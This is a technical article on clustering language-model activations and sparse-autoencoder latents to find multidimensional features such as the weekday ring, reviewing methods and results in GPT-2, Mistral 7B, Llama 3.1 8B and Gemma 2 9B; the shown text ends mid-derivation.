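# Clustering raw language-model activations to find multidimensional features

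## What is clustered, and what it is meant to find

Clustering raw activations is a way to search a language model for multidimensional features, which are quantities the model stores in a plane or larger subspace instead of along a single direction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out which variables a trained network computes with. Most work in that field has looked for single directions, and its standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents each feature it learns as a single direction.

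### The weekday circle

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, an activation has 768 coordinates. The best-known multidimensional feature is the day of the week.

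When a model's activations at the names of the days are projected onto a suitable plane, the seven days form a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, reported such rings in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, plot one in Mistral 7B's eighth layer. They showed that the ring affects the model's predictions by moving the activation at a day token around it, which shifted the probabilities for day names correspondingly.

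No single direction can represent the days of the week arranged in a circle. Along an axis through Monday and the centre, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. A second coordinate is needed to distinguish the days in each pair.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation $x$ it gives

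$$x = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j + e(x), \qquad a_j(x) = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + c_j).$$

Each unit $j$ is a latent. Its strength $a_j(x)$ is never negative and is zero on most tokens, because $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. The decoder direction $d_j$ is the fixed vector that the latent adds when it is active. The terms $b$ and $c_j$ are constants, and the SAE error $e(x)$ is what the reconstruction leaves out. Training reduces this error while limiting the number or total strength of active latents. The autoencoders in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual models, have between 10,000 and 100,000 latents, with hundreds active on a token.

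This design is poorly suited to a ring. A few latents spanning the plane could reproduce every weekday if two fired together, but the sparsity penalty discourages the second from firing. Engels and colleagues argue that the dictionary will therefore tend to contain many directions in the plane, each representing one stretch of the ring. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if only one latent can fire at a time, the number needed to represent a continuous two-dimensional feature grows at least in proportion to the feature's radius divided by the permitted error. Under that restriction, keeping every error on a full circle below a tenth of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced latents. If two can fire at once, three latents are enough to reproduce the circle exactly.

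Dalili and Mahdavi also show that for one common penalty, on the summed strengths, extra directions lower the training loss even when the dictionary already contains a basis for the plane. So a small dictionary or a short training run doesn't explain the splitting. Someone who reads the latents one at a time will see a "Monday" latent and perhaps an "early in the week" latent, but nothing that indicates a ring.

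### Many small subspaces in one vector

The activation vector that contains the weekday plane also encodes the language of the text, the word's grammatical role, the topic, and much more. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the original model of superposition, each feature has one direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions must overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. The scheme can still work when few features are non-zero on the same input.

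Engels and colleagues widened the directions into subspaces. In the version that Dalili and Mahdavi write down,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{F} V_i z_i + \xi.$$

The columns of $V_i$ form an orthonormal basis for the subspace of feature $i$, $z_i$ is the position within that subspace, and $\xi$ is noise. For weekdays, $V_i$ has two columns and $z_i$ is a point on the ring. Only a few of the $F$ features are non-zero on any one token, and any direction in one feature's subspace is nearly perpendicular to any direction in another's. If every subspace is one-dimensional, this reduces to the original model.

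Nobody has shown that real networks obey this equation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a similar model, a sum of manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces, such as the ring itself). They say they chose it because they can treat it rigorously, not as a claim about language models. The equation also doesn't specify how the values are arranged within each subspace. The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* considers that arrangement the interesting part of the weekday finding, because the days are in order as well as in a shared subspace.

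Any two single directions together span a plane, so the model needs a rule for what counts as one two-dimensional feature and what is merely a pair. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it in either of two ways:

- into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names;
- into parts that never occur together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

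A feature that allows neither split is irreducible. The coordinates of the weekday ring are not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The ring also does not divide cleanly into exclusive parts. A straight line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon, so at least five of the seven days need both coordinates, however the axes are rotated. A round Gaussian cloud also spans a plane, but it is reducible because its two coordinates are independent. Real activations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each one is met.

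### Subspace clustering

If features lie in subspaces, one way to look for them is to sort activations by subspace. Statisticians and computer-vision researchers had tools for this well before language models. Subspace clustering assumes that each data point lies in or near one of several low-dimensional subspaces, and estimates both the subspaces and which one each point belongs to. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, used it to separate moving objects in video and to sort photographs of faces taken under varying light.

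Ordinary clustering is poorly suited to finding multidimensional features. K-means, the most familiar method, groups points around centroids, which are the averages of its clusters, but points in a subspace may be spread anywhere within it. Running K-means on the weekday ring with one cluster puts the centroid in the empty middle. With seven clusters, each day gets its own, and the result doesn't show that the days form a single ring.

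The K-subspaces method keeps the loop of K-means but puts a subspace where the centroid was. It looks for $K$ groups $C_k$ and orthonormal bases $U_k$ that make the total squared distance from the points to their subspaces as small as possible:

$$\min \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - U_k U_k^{\top} x_i \rVert^2.$$

Starting from $K$ guessed subspaces, it repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

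1. Assign each point to its nearest subspace, which is the one in which the point's projection is longest.
2. Refit each subspace to its points by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions that account for most of their spread.

Neither step can raise the total, so the loop always settles. Lipor, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces*, stress that the result depends heavily on the initial guess. The usual remedy is to restart many times and keep the run with the lowest total. In the worst case, even finding a solution within a constant factor of the best is computationally intractable, however large the constant, which makes the problem harder than K-means.

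K-subspaces is fast, which is a strong advantage when clustering millions of activations. In *Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that one pass takes time proportional to the number of points, whereas many competing methods take time proportional to at least its square. The user normally has to supply the dimension of each subspace, although Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the largest drop in the PCA spectrum. The subspaces all pass through the origin, so a circle whose plane does not pass through the origin takes up three dimensions instead of two unless the user subtracts the mean first.

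Elhamifar and Vidal's self-expressive variant writes each point as a combination of as few other points as possible, without guessing any subspaces, because the sparsest combination should use points from the same subspace as the point itself. The coefficients become links in a graph, and spectral clustering, a standard graph-cutting method, divides the graph into groups.

### Why whole activations break the assumption

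Both variants assume that each point lies in one subspace. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011), a signal-processing paper, calls this condition one-block sparsity, meaning that each signal uses a single block of the dictionary. Under the superposition model, however, an activation uses many blocks at once.

The damage is easy to count. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, point out that a signal made by adding vectors from $k$ of $m$ subspaces does lie in a single subspace, the sum of those $k$, but that there are $\binom{m}{k}$ such sums. Take a modest model with 1,000 two-dimensional features, of which 20 are active on each token. Every activation then lies in a 40-dimensional subspace, and the number of candidates is

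$$\binom{1000}{20} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{41}.$$

Hardly any two tokens have the same combination of features. Ten billion tokens form about $5 \times 10^{19}$ pairs, but if all combinations were equally likely, the expected number of pairs with the same 20 features would be roughly $10^{-22}$. Two random tokens would have 0.4 features in common on average, and about two thirds of pairs would have none. Yet recovering a 40-dimensional subspace takes at least 40 points that lie in it.

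Real features occur in fewer combinations than they would if they combined at random, because related features, such as those for weekdays, months, meetings and opening hours, tend to appear together. But the margin is enormous, and 20 active features is a low guess compared with the hundreds of active latents found with SAEs.

K-subspaces would still return $K$ subspaces from such data, because the algorithm always converges, but there is little reason to expect the weekday plane among them. The objective sums squared distances over all tokens, so a feature active on one token in several thousand barely affects it. The fitted subspaces will mostly follow whatever varies strongly across the whole collection.

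The same variety of feature combinations that ruins clustering can help sparse dictionary learning, which models the sum of features directly. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, for one-dimensional features, if the inputs cover each combination of features, then any rival dictionary that is efficient in size and description length either matches the true one or needs at least twice as many features to describe some inputs. This is a good reason to start from an SAE, and it explains why most of the literature does.

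### Cluster the latents, or prepare the activations

One way around this problem is to cluster SAE latents instead of activations. If the SAE has separated the features well, each latent's decoder direction belongs to one feature, so the one-subspace assumption that fails for activations holds at least roughly for decoder directions. There are also far fewer vectors to cluster, tens of thousands instead of billions. Engels and colleagues group decoder directions that point in similar ways, keep only one group's contribution to each reconstruction, and inspect the resulting cloud of points for shapes such as rings. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) runs K-subspaces on decoder directions, which he prefers to token activations because they reveal which latents write into similar parts of the residual stream. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the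 interpretability company Goodfire, instead groups latents by statistical dependence in their firing patterns.

All these versions are limited by how well the SAE captures the model's features. If the dictionary missed a feature, that feature is left in the SAE error, and no grouping of latents can recover it. A feature split across many latents is recovered only if the grouping rule happens to put those latents together, and a latent that represents two features will make both less distinct.

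The other strategy returns to the activations and tries to make the one-subspace assumption true of them. It has three steps: condition, subtract, cluster.

Conditioning means keeping only the activations of a chosen token type, template or context. It is meant to reduce the number of feature combinations and make the feature of interest less rare. Restricting the toy model to weekday tokens makes the weekday plane active on every point, but the other 19 features can still combine in about $6.8 \times 10^{39}$ ways. A tighter context leaves far fewer combinations. Bhalla and colleagues fill a fixed template with values of one concept, so that the strings differ mainly in that concept. Features that the template holds constant add the same vector to every activation, so subtracting the mean removes them. If 17 of the 20 active features were constant and the other three came from a pool of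 ten, only 120 combinations would remain.

The filter has to keep tokens that differ in the feature's value, though. If it keeps only "Monday", the ring shrinks to a point. Filtering also brings back some of the prior knowledge that an unsupervised search was supposed to avoid, because someone must decide which tokens to keep.

Subtraction is meant to remove the features that still vary within the filtered set. Even when every activation comes from the token "Tuesday" in ordinary prose, topic and tone change from sentence to sentence. An SAE already captures much of this variation, so one can subtract its contributions and keep the rest. Ideally, this removes 19 of the 20 terms and leaves a single subspace, as K-subspaces requires. Subtraction also focuses the search on whatever the SAE's dictionary failed to capture, which clustering the latents cannot find.

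Subtracting the SAE's full reconstruction leaves only the SAE error. If the dictionary had already rebuilt the weekday ring from many small pieces, this also removes the ring. A partial residual instead subtracts only the contributions of latents outside a chosen group, so it keeps that group's contribution along with the error. Both methods leave the SAE's errors on the other 19 features in the data.

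The last step, clustering, is meant to remove the restriction to single directions. It can recover a plane directly instead of reassembling it from latents, and it can separate points that carry different features into different subspaces, such as the weekdays and months in a set of date words. The output is a list of subspaces and the points that belong to each. K-subspaces would fit a plane to a Gaussian cloud as easily as to a ring, so finding the order of the days, or whether the feature is irreducible, requires examining the points within the subspace.

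## Clustering dictionary latents in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B

Clustering activations is worthwhile only if it finds features that clustering SAE latents does not. Clustering latents is easier because trained SAEs already exist for many open models. In the best-known search of this kind, Engels and colleagues clustered latents from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B and found features for weekdays, months and years without labelling any tokens. Later researchers have kept most of the procedure but changed the rule for grouping latents.

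### From decoder directions to rings

The procedure begins with the decoder directions alone. Engels and colleagues compare every pair by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert},$$

which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the simplest version they link two latents whenever the similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of latents becomes a cluster. Latents in different clusters are then never very similar, so the clusters should span nearly perpendicular subspaces, as the superposition model says features do. (Strongly negative similarities slip through: two opposite directions span the same line but get no link.)

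Engels and colleagues use the sparsity penalty to explain why a whole ring should land in one cluster. The penalty leads the SAE to cover the weekday plane with many latents, each for one stretch of the ring. Neighbouring latents then point in nearly the same direction, so the links between them survive the threshold and form a chain all the way round.

The clustering has to link latents through a chain of neighbours, because latents on opposite sides of the ring are not similar. If seven directions are evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62 and directions three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 keeps this ring together. With only five directions, the neighbours' cosine drops to 0.31, and the same threshold splits the ring into five isolated latents. The argument therefore works only if the SAE splits the feature finely enough.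 Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of a real cluster usually measures intensity and that the ring lies in the second and third, so the full shape is closer to a cone. A component that all the latents share raises every cosine among them, which helps keep the cluster connected.

The first test of the idea used artificial data, ten-dimensional points that each lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. An SAE with 64 latents learned directions that lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other, and spectral clustering separated the two sets of directions perfectly. The test was easy because each point came from a single circle and was never a sum of points from both, so the data had no superposition.

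For GPT-2, they took a public SAE with about 25,000 latents and used spectral clustering to divide them into 1,000 groups. Mistral's SAE, which they trained on over a billion tokens, was too large for spectral clustering, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a similarity below 0.5 and took the connected components, which contained between 2 and 1,000 latents each. Whether the weekday cluster appeared depended little on the number of neighbours and more on the threshold. A low threshold merged all the latents into one cluster and a high one isolated every latent, but the weekday cluster appeared across a fairly wide range in between.

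| | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 7 | 8 |
| Latents in the SAE | about 25,000 | 65,536 |
| Clusters | 1,000 | about 2,700 |
| Clusters inspected by eye | about 500 | about 2,000 |
| Clear rings | weekdays, months, years of the 20th century | weekdays, months |

To see what a cluster $C$ represents, they run text through the SAE and keep only that cluster's part of each reconstruction,

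$$\hat{x}_C = \sum_{j \in C} a_j(x)\, d_j,$$

skipping tokens on which none of its latents fires. They then apply PCA to the resulting points and plot pairs of components.

### Scoring a cluster for irreducibility

Looking at thousands of plots is slow, so Engels and colleagues also turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two numbers. For a two-dimensional cloud of points $f$, the separability index is

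$$S(f) = \min_{R} I(a; b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after a rotation $R$, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one coordinate reveals about the other. The computation tries 1,000 angles, sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and estimates

$$I = \sum_{m=1}^{40} \sum_{n=1}^{40} q_{mn} \log \frac{q_{mn}}{r_m\, s_n},$$

where $q_{mn}$ is the share of the points in row $m$ and column $n$ of the grid, and $r_m$ and $s_n$ are the shares in that whole row and that whole column.

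If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, the index is zero and the feature is reducible. A cluster that seldom fires can score well by accident, because a few hundred points leave most of the 1,600 cells empty, which inflates the estimated mutual information.

The $\epsilon$-mixture index covers the other way of being reducible, in which the feature consists of parts that never occur together:

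$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c} \; P\!\left( |v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v \cdot f + c)^2\big]} \right).$$

In words, it finds the straight line whose surrounding band contains the largest share of the points. The band's half-width is $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. Engels and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and find the line by gradient descent. A large share means that many of the feature's values need only one coordinate. On synthetic data, the band contained 64% of the points for a feature they classed as a mixture and 18% for one they classed as irreducible. If the days of the week were equally common and formed a perfect heptagon, the share would be 2/7, or 29%, because the best line passes through two corners.

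An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over up to four planes per GPT-2 cluster and ranked all 1,000 clusters by $(1 - M_\epsilon)\,S$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different way of combining the two indices put weekdays 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

The indices are therefore useful for narrowing the search but poor at identifying multidimensional features on their own. Someone who read only the top 30 of the 1,000 clusters would have seen all three rings, but also 27 other clusters. Engels and colleagues, who had already picked out the rings by eye, could not say what most of those 27 represent.

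The search found few rings, with three among some 500 inspected GPT-2 clusters (0.6%) and two among some 2,000 in Mistral (0.1%). Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise some high-scoring features, most features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. Another method could find more under any of the first three explanations but not under the last, and their search doesn't show which of the four is right.

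### Do the models use the rings?

A ring in a plot could be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Engels and colleagues tested this with calendar arithmetic, in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the rings but can't do this arithmetic, so the causal evidence comes only from the larger models.

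The intervention works on the activation at the day or month token:

1. Reduce the activations from all the prompts to their five leading principal components, and fit a linear map that sends each day to its place on a unit circle.
2. In a given prompt, replace the day's position on the circle with that of another day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts.

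The last step makes the test demanding, because the later layers receive the position on the ring and almost nothing else about which day or month the prompt named. Engels and colleagues then subtracted the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the answer for the substituted day or month from that of the original answer. In the early layers of both models, over 294 weekday and 1,584 month substitutions, moving the point on the circle had nearly as large an effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the substituted day or month. It usually had a larger effect than swapping all five leading components. When they placed the point inside or outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

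Those planes came from labelled prompts, so the more relevant test for clustering used the plane that the SAE latents had revealed in Mistral's layer 8. Interventions in that plane gave an average logit difference of −2.01, against −2.58 for the plane fitted to the labelled prompts (lower means a stronger effect). When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave −2.32, while the other had no effect (0.029). They did use labels to place the days around the circle within the SAE's plane, but clustering had supplied a plane that the model uses and that transferred better to layer 6 than the supervised one.

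The ring also represents values between the days. In Mistral's layer 30, "very early on Monday" falls on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late" on the Tuesday side. The Mistral clusters contain a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. The few features that latent clustering finds are therefore good ones, but how much it misses is still an open question.

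### Capture, shattering and dilution

Cosine clustering relies on an assumption about how an SAE divides up a ring, and Bhalla and colleagues tested that assumption. They distinguish three ways latents can represent a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions.

In capture, one small group of latents serves the entire manifold. Formally, there is a set $S$ of at most $k$ latents such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j(x)\, d_j \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

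At one extreme, the latents act as coordinate axes, and the same ones fire everywhere on the manifold. At the other, called shattering, each latent responds to its own patch of the manifold and almost no two fire together, as expected from Engels and colleagues' argument. Dilution lies in between: several latents fire at each point and neighboring points share many of them, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

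Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture can happen under three conditions: the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. An idealised sparse encoder will then represent the manifold with those $k$ latents and hardly any others. For a plane ($k=2$), the cosine limit is 1/3. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 1/2, so the third condition excludes a ring split finely among many latents. The theorem is no reason to expect that training produces a dictionary that meets these conditions.

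To see what training produces, they built a benchmark with known answers. It contains 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments), and each manifold lies in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to fire at once. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked as many latents as the manifold has dimensions and measured how much of its variance those latents alone reproduced.

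The SAEs passed through all three regimes. With very few active latents, manifolds shattered across latents that they shared with unrelated manifolds. Capture was best at about four active latents and gave way to dilution above that. This peak is puzzling because four manifolds drawn at random span 10.5 dimensions on average, so four latents can't capture them all in the sense of the definition. On the same benchmark, measuring which latents influence one another's firing separates the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, closer to the optimum expected from the definition.

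The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Bhalla and colleagues say that superposition arises when the manifolds' dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space, but theirs add up to 126 in a 128-dimensional space. The test is still harder than the two circles of Engels and colleagues, because the random subspaces overlap and each point mixes four manifolds. A language model's activations are presumably much more crowded.

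On Llama 3.1 8B, they trained SAEs of five designs at layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained at least 85% of the variance. They obtained reference manifolds by PCA on templated prompts. The results showed dilution, meaning that a manifold's reconstruction improved as latents were added one at a time and levelled off only when their number was well above the manifold's dimension. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

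This supports one half of Engels and colleagues' argument, that SAEs use many more latents for a manifold than it has dimensions. The other half, that those latents point in similar directions, looks less certain. A latent for years ending in 3 doesn't represent one stretch of a curve, and there is no obvious reason for its direction to be similar to that of a latent for the 1980s. Goodfire, where Bhalla and colleagues did the work, gives a simpler example. One latent labelled as being about cold weather fires at one end of the temperature manifold, and another about extreme heat fires at the other. Cosine clustering can group them only if an unbroken chain of intermediate latents connects them. Under capture, the latents may even be perpendicular, in which case cosine similarity gives no basis for grouping them.

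Bhalla and colleagues tested this directly, but their evidence is thin. They took the three leading latents for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared five measures of relatedness. Neither cosine similarity nor the correlation of latent strengths separated the three groups. But nine latents make only 36 pairs, and three latents per manifold are too few to form a chain. They also chose each new latent for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained, which favours latents that point in different directions and so puts cosine similarity at a disadvantage. The result shows that cosine similarity can fail to reveal a manifold, but not how often this happens, and cosine similarity did reveal the weekday manifold in GPT-2 and Mistral.

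When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs, the individual decoder directions matched poorly, but the coordinates that the SAEs assigned to points on the same manifold agreed closely. A method that finds the manifold should therefore give more repeatable results than one that examines latents one at a time, however it groups latents.

### Grouping latents by when they fire

If direction is an unreliable guide to which latents belong together, the obvious alternative is to group them by when they fire. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tried this on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B in a summer research programme in 2024. They scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents, and ran PCA on the activation strengths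 within each group.

Their method found weekday and month clusters again. It also found a cluster in Gemma's layer 12 that is quite unlike a ring and fires on the word "of" after an expression of quantity. A central latent is active throughout, and others respond to "one of", "some of" or "all of". The text tends to have a phrase like "many of" when the "some" latent is stronger, and one like "almost all of" when the "all" latent is stronger. PCA arranges these cases along a continuum. Another cluster, in GPT-2, tracks how far a character is from the start of a link's subdirectory.

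However, this signal fades as dictionaries grow. Latents in wider SAEs fired together less often, and the clusters became smaller and rarer. Clarke and colleagues conclude that such clusters are mostly a feature of small SAEs with coarse latents. Another reading, in the terms of Bhalla and colleagues, is that a wider SAE may still represent the manifold, but with narrower latents that fire separately and so can't be found by counting joint firings.

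The repair that Bhalla and colleagues propose treats taking turns as evidence as well. They record only whether each latent is on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big( \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i \Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct relation between two latents after accounting for all the others, so two latents related only through a shared topic should have a weak coupling if other latents track that topic. The signs of the couplings identify the regime. Captured manifolds give positive couplings because their latents fire together, shattered ones give negative couplings because their latents exclude each other, and diluted ones give a mixture of both.

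Fitting the model exactly is infeasible for a large dictionary, so the method uses pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each latent's state from the states of the others. It then runs Louvain, a standard algorithm for finding tightly connected groups in a network, on the absolute values $|J_{ij}|$, so that attraction and exclusion both count as links. As a final check, the PCA spectrum of the latent strengths within a group must drop sharply, a sign of a low-dimensional shape. On the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding through each group reproduced the shapes of all eight types.

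In the comparison on nine Llama latents, the two cleanest separations came from Ising couplings and from conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires given that another does. That test therefore offers little reason to prefer the more elaborate Ising model to the simpler statistic.

There are two reasons to expect worse results on a real dictionary than on the benchmark. First, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, capture and shattering produce well-defined groups of couplings but dilution does not, and they place real SAEs in the dilution regime. Second, when two rare latents never fire together, this is only weak evidence that they exclude each other. If two independent latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they would fire together about five times by chance in the 500 million tokens used to train the SAEs, and 0.7% of such pairs would never fire together. A dictionary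 of 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, so even a small fraction of them is a large number. Many of the latents that divide up a narrow concept are likely to be rare enough to have this problem.

They ran the full procedure on one of the SAEs with 32,768 latents, an average of 64 of which are active per token. The procedure separated three manifolds that they already knew from labelled data: temperature, colours and political bias. Colours form a curved surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along it, while temperature and political bias are each a single continuous scale. They don't name the weekday ring among the recovered manifolds. They also report a manifold that nobody had looked for, which represents epistemic uncertainty in scientific text, from precise measurements to rough ones.

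The uncertainty manifold is the best argument for an unsupervised search, since no one would have written a template for it, but it is also the finding with the least evidence. Bhalla and colleagues show that moving activations along several of their known manifolds changes the model's output smoothly, but they report no such experiment for this one. They also don't report how many groups the procedure returned or how many were meaningless, so its yield can't be compared with Engels and colleagues' 0.6% and 0.1%. They call recovering manifolds from a finished dictionary "possible but unreliable". Goodfire doubts that it is the most efficient method and is working on new architectures for recovering manifolds.

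### K-subspaces on the dictionary of Gemma 2 9B

Levinson kept the decoder directions but clustered them with K-subspaces. This fixes one failure of cosine similarity, because two perpendicular latents can now join the same cluster if they lie in a subspace that other latents share. It doesn't fix capture, because any two directions span a plane exactly, so at least three latents must lie in a plane before there is evidence that the plane is meaningful. The method therefore depends on the SAE having used more latents than the feature has dimensions, which Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest it usually does.

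Small transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process with unseen states, represent the probability of each current state as a point in a simplex, which is a triangle for three states and a tetrahedron for four. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. The point's barycentric coordinates, which are weights on the corners that add up to one, give the probabilities. Levinson wanted to know whether a model trained on ordinary text also has simplices.

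He first tried the pipeline on a small transformer trained on five such processes at once, where he knew the right answer. It recovered all five, but the clusters explained between 31% and 89% of the variance in the true belief states, with a mean of 61%.

For the real search, he used a public SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and ran K-subspaces once with 512 clusters and once with 768. He fitted a neural network to each candidate cluster that represents points as mixtures of a few extreme examples, or corners, and looked for the number of corners beyond which the fit stopped improving much. Thirteen clusters, with 4 to 26 latents each, passed this screen. Eleven looked like triangles and two like tetrahedra. As a control, he divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of those groups also passed. If random groups passed as easily as real ones,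 a split of 13 to 3 or better would happen about 1% of the time, so the clustering finds latents with some shared geometry.

A triangle in a plot can still be an accident of tiling, with three latents that each cover a region and no mixture between them. Levinson's main test therefore asks whether the barycentric coordinates predict the probabilities of 50 next tokens better than the best single latent in the cluster does. He ran it separately on points near the corners and points in the interior. Three clusters passed near the corners and four in the interior. Two of those passed both times, so five of the thirteen passed at least once. None of the three random groups did, going by the reported values. (One caption in the paper counts a random group as passing in the interior, but the table beneath it gives all three a p-value of 1.)

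Levinson calls five passes against none his central result, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, three groups drawn at random from these sixteen would all fail 29% of the time. The comparison also favors a triangle's barycentric coordinates, because they supply two independent numbers and a single latent supplies one. A cluster that combines two unrelated, informative latents could therefore pass. Levinson raises a similar concern about the cluster with the strongest result, whose 26 latents range from programming syntax to social inequality.

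His other main test pushed activations towards a chosen corner and asked a second language model whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Eight of the thirteen clusters had corners distinct enough to test, and they scored between 0.12 and 0.42, while the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one cluster both passed the prediction test and scored above every random group. It has six latents, and its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text, though the evaluating model almost never recognised the second-person corner. Even for this cluster, the advantage in prediction vanished for points in the interior, where a real mixture should show it most clearly. The evidence for belief states therefore amounts to one partial success among thirteen clusters, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

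Levinson clusters decoder directions instead of token activations because they give a "model-based notion" of which latents write to similar parts of the residual stream. This reason isn't persuasive, because the language model's layers write to the residual stream with their own weights. The SAE learned its decoder directions from activations under a sparsity penalty, so they are one step further from the model than the activations are. Levinson also reports no run on activations, so clustering decoder directions is a design choice rather than a finding.

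Bhalla and colleagues also cluster latents, but they give a much better reason. When several manifolds add up in one activation, no single label is correct for that point. This objection is sound for whole activations, but it is much weaker if conditioning and subtraction leave only one feature that varies, a case that neither paper tested. Clustering latents also can't recover what the SAE missed, and the SAEs they analysed leave between 4% and 15% of the variance in Llama's activations unexplained, though some of that is surely noise.

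## Restricting the activations to one token type or context

The first step in clustering raw activations is conditioning, which means keeping only tokens on which the feature of interest is active but takes different values. The researcher can hold everything else the activations encode constant, average it out, or leave it in, hoping that the feature of interest varies more.

There are three ways to filter, listed here from the one that needs the least prior knowledge to the one that needs the most:

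- Keep one token type, such as every opening bracket in a body of code. The researcher only needs to know that the feature is active there, because the surrounding text supplies its values.
- Write templated prompts, which fill one slot of a fixed sentence with different values of one quantity. The researcher has to name the quantity and list its values.
- Average by label. The researcher finds the quantity's value at every token, for example how deeply each bracket is nested, and replaces all the tokens that share a value with their mean activation.

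### How large a ring must be for PCA to find it

PCA returns a leading plane from any set of points, including pure noise. Statisticians have worked out when that plane reflects a real signal, using the spiked covariance model. In this model the background has the same variance in every direction, here set to 1, except for a few directions called spikes, which have a larger variance $\lambda$. For $n$ points in $p$ dimensions, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the condition for PCA to find a spike as

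$$\lambda > 1 + \sqrt{p/n}.$$

Below this threshold, PCA's leading direction is nearly perpendicular to the spike when $p$ and $n$ are large. *Sparse PCA* (2024) calls this result the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. A ring needs two spikes, and *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) gives the same threshold for each of several spikes.

Points spread evenly around a circle of radius $r$ have a variance of $r^2/2$ along each of its two axes. Adding the background gives $\lambda = 1 + r^2/2$, so PCA can detect the circle only if

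$$\frac{r^2}{2} > \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

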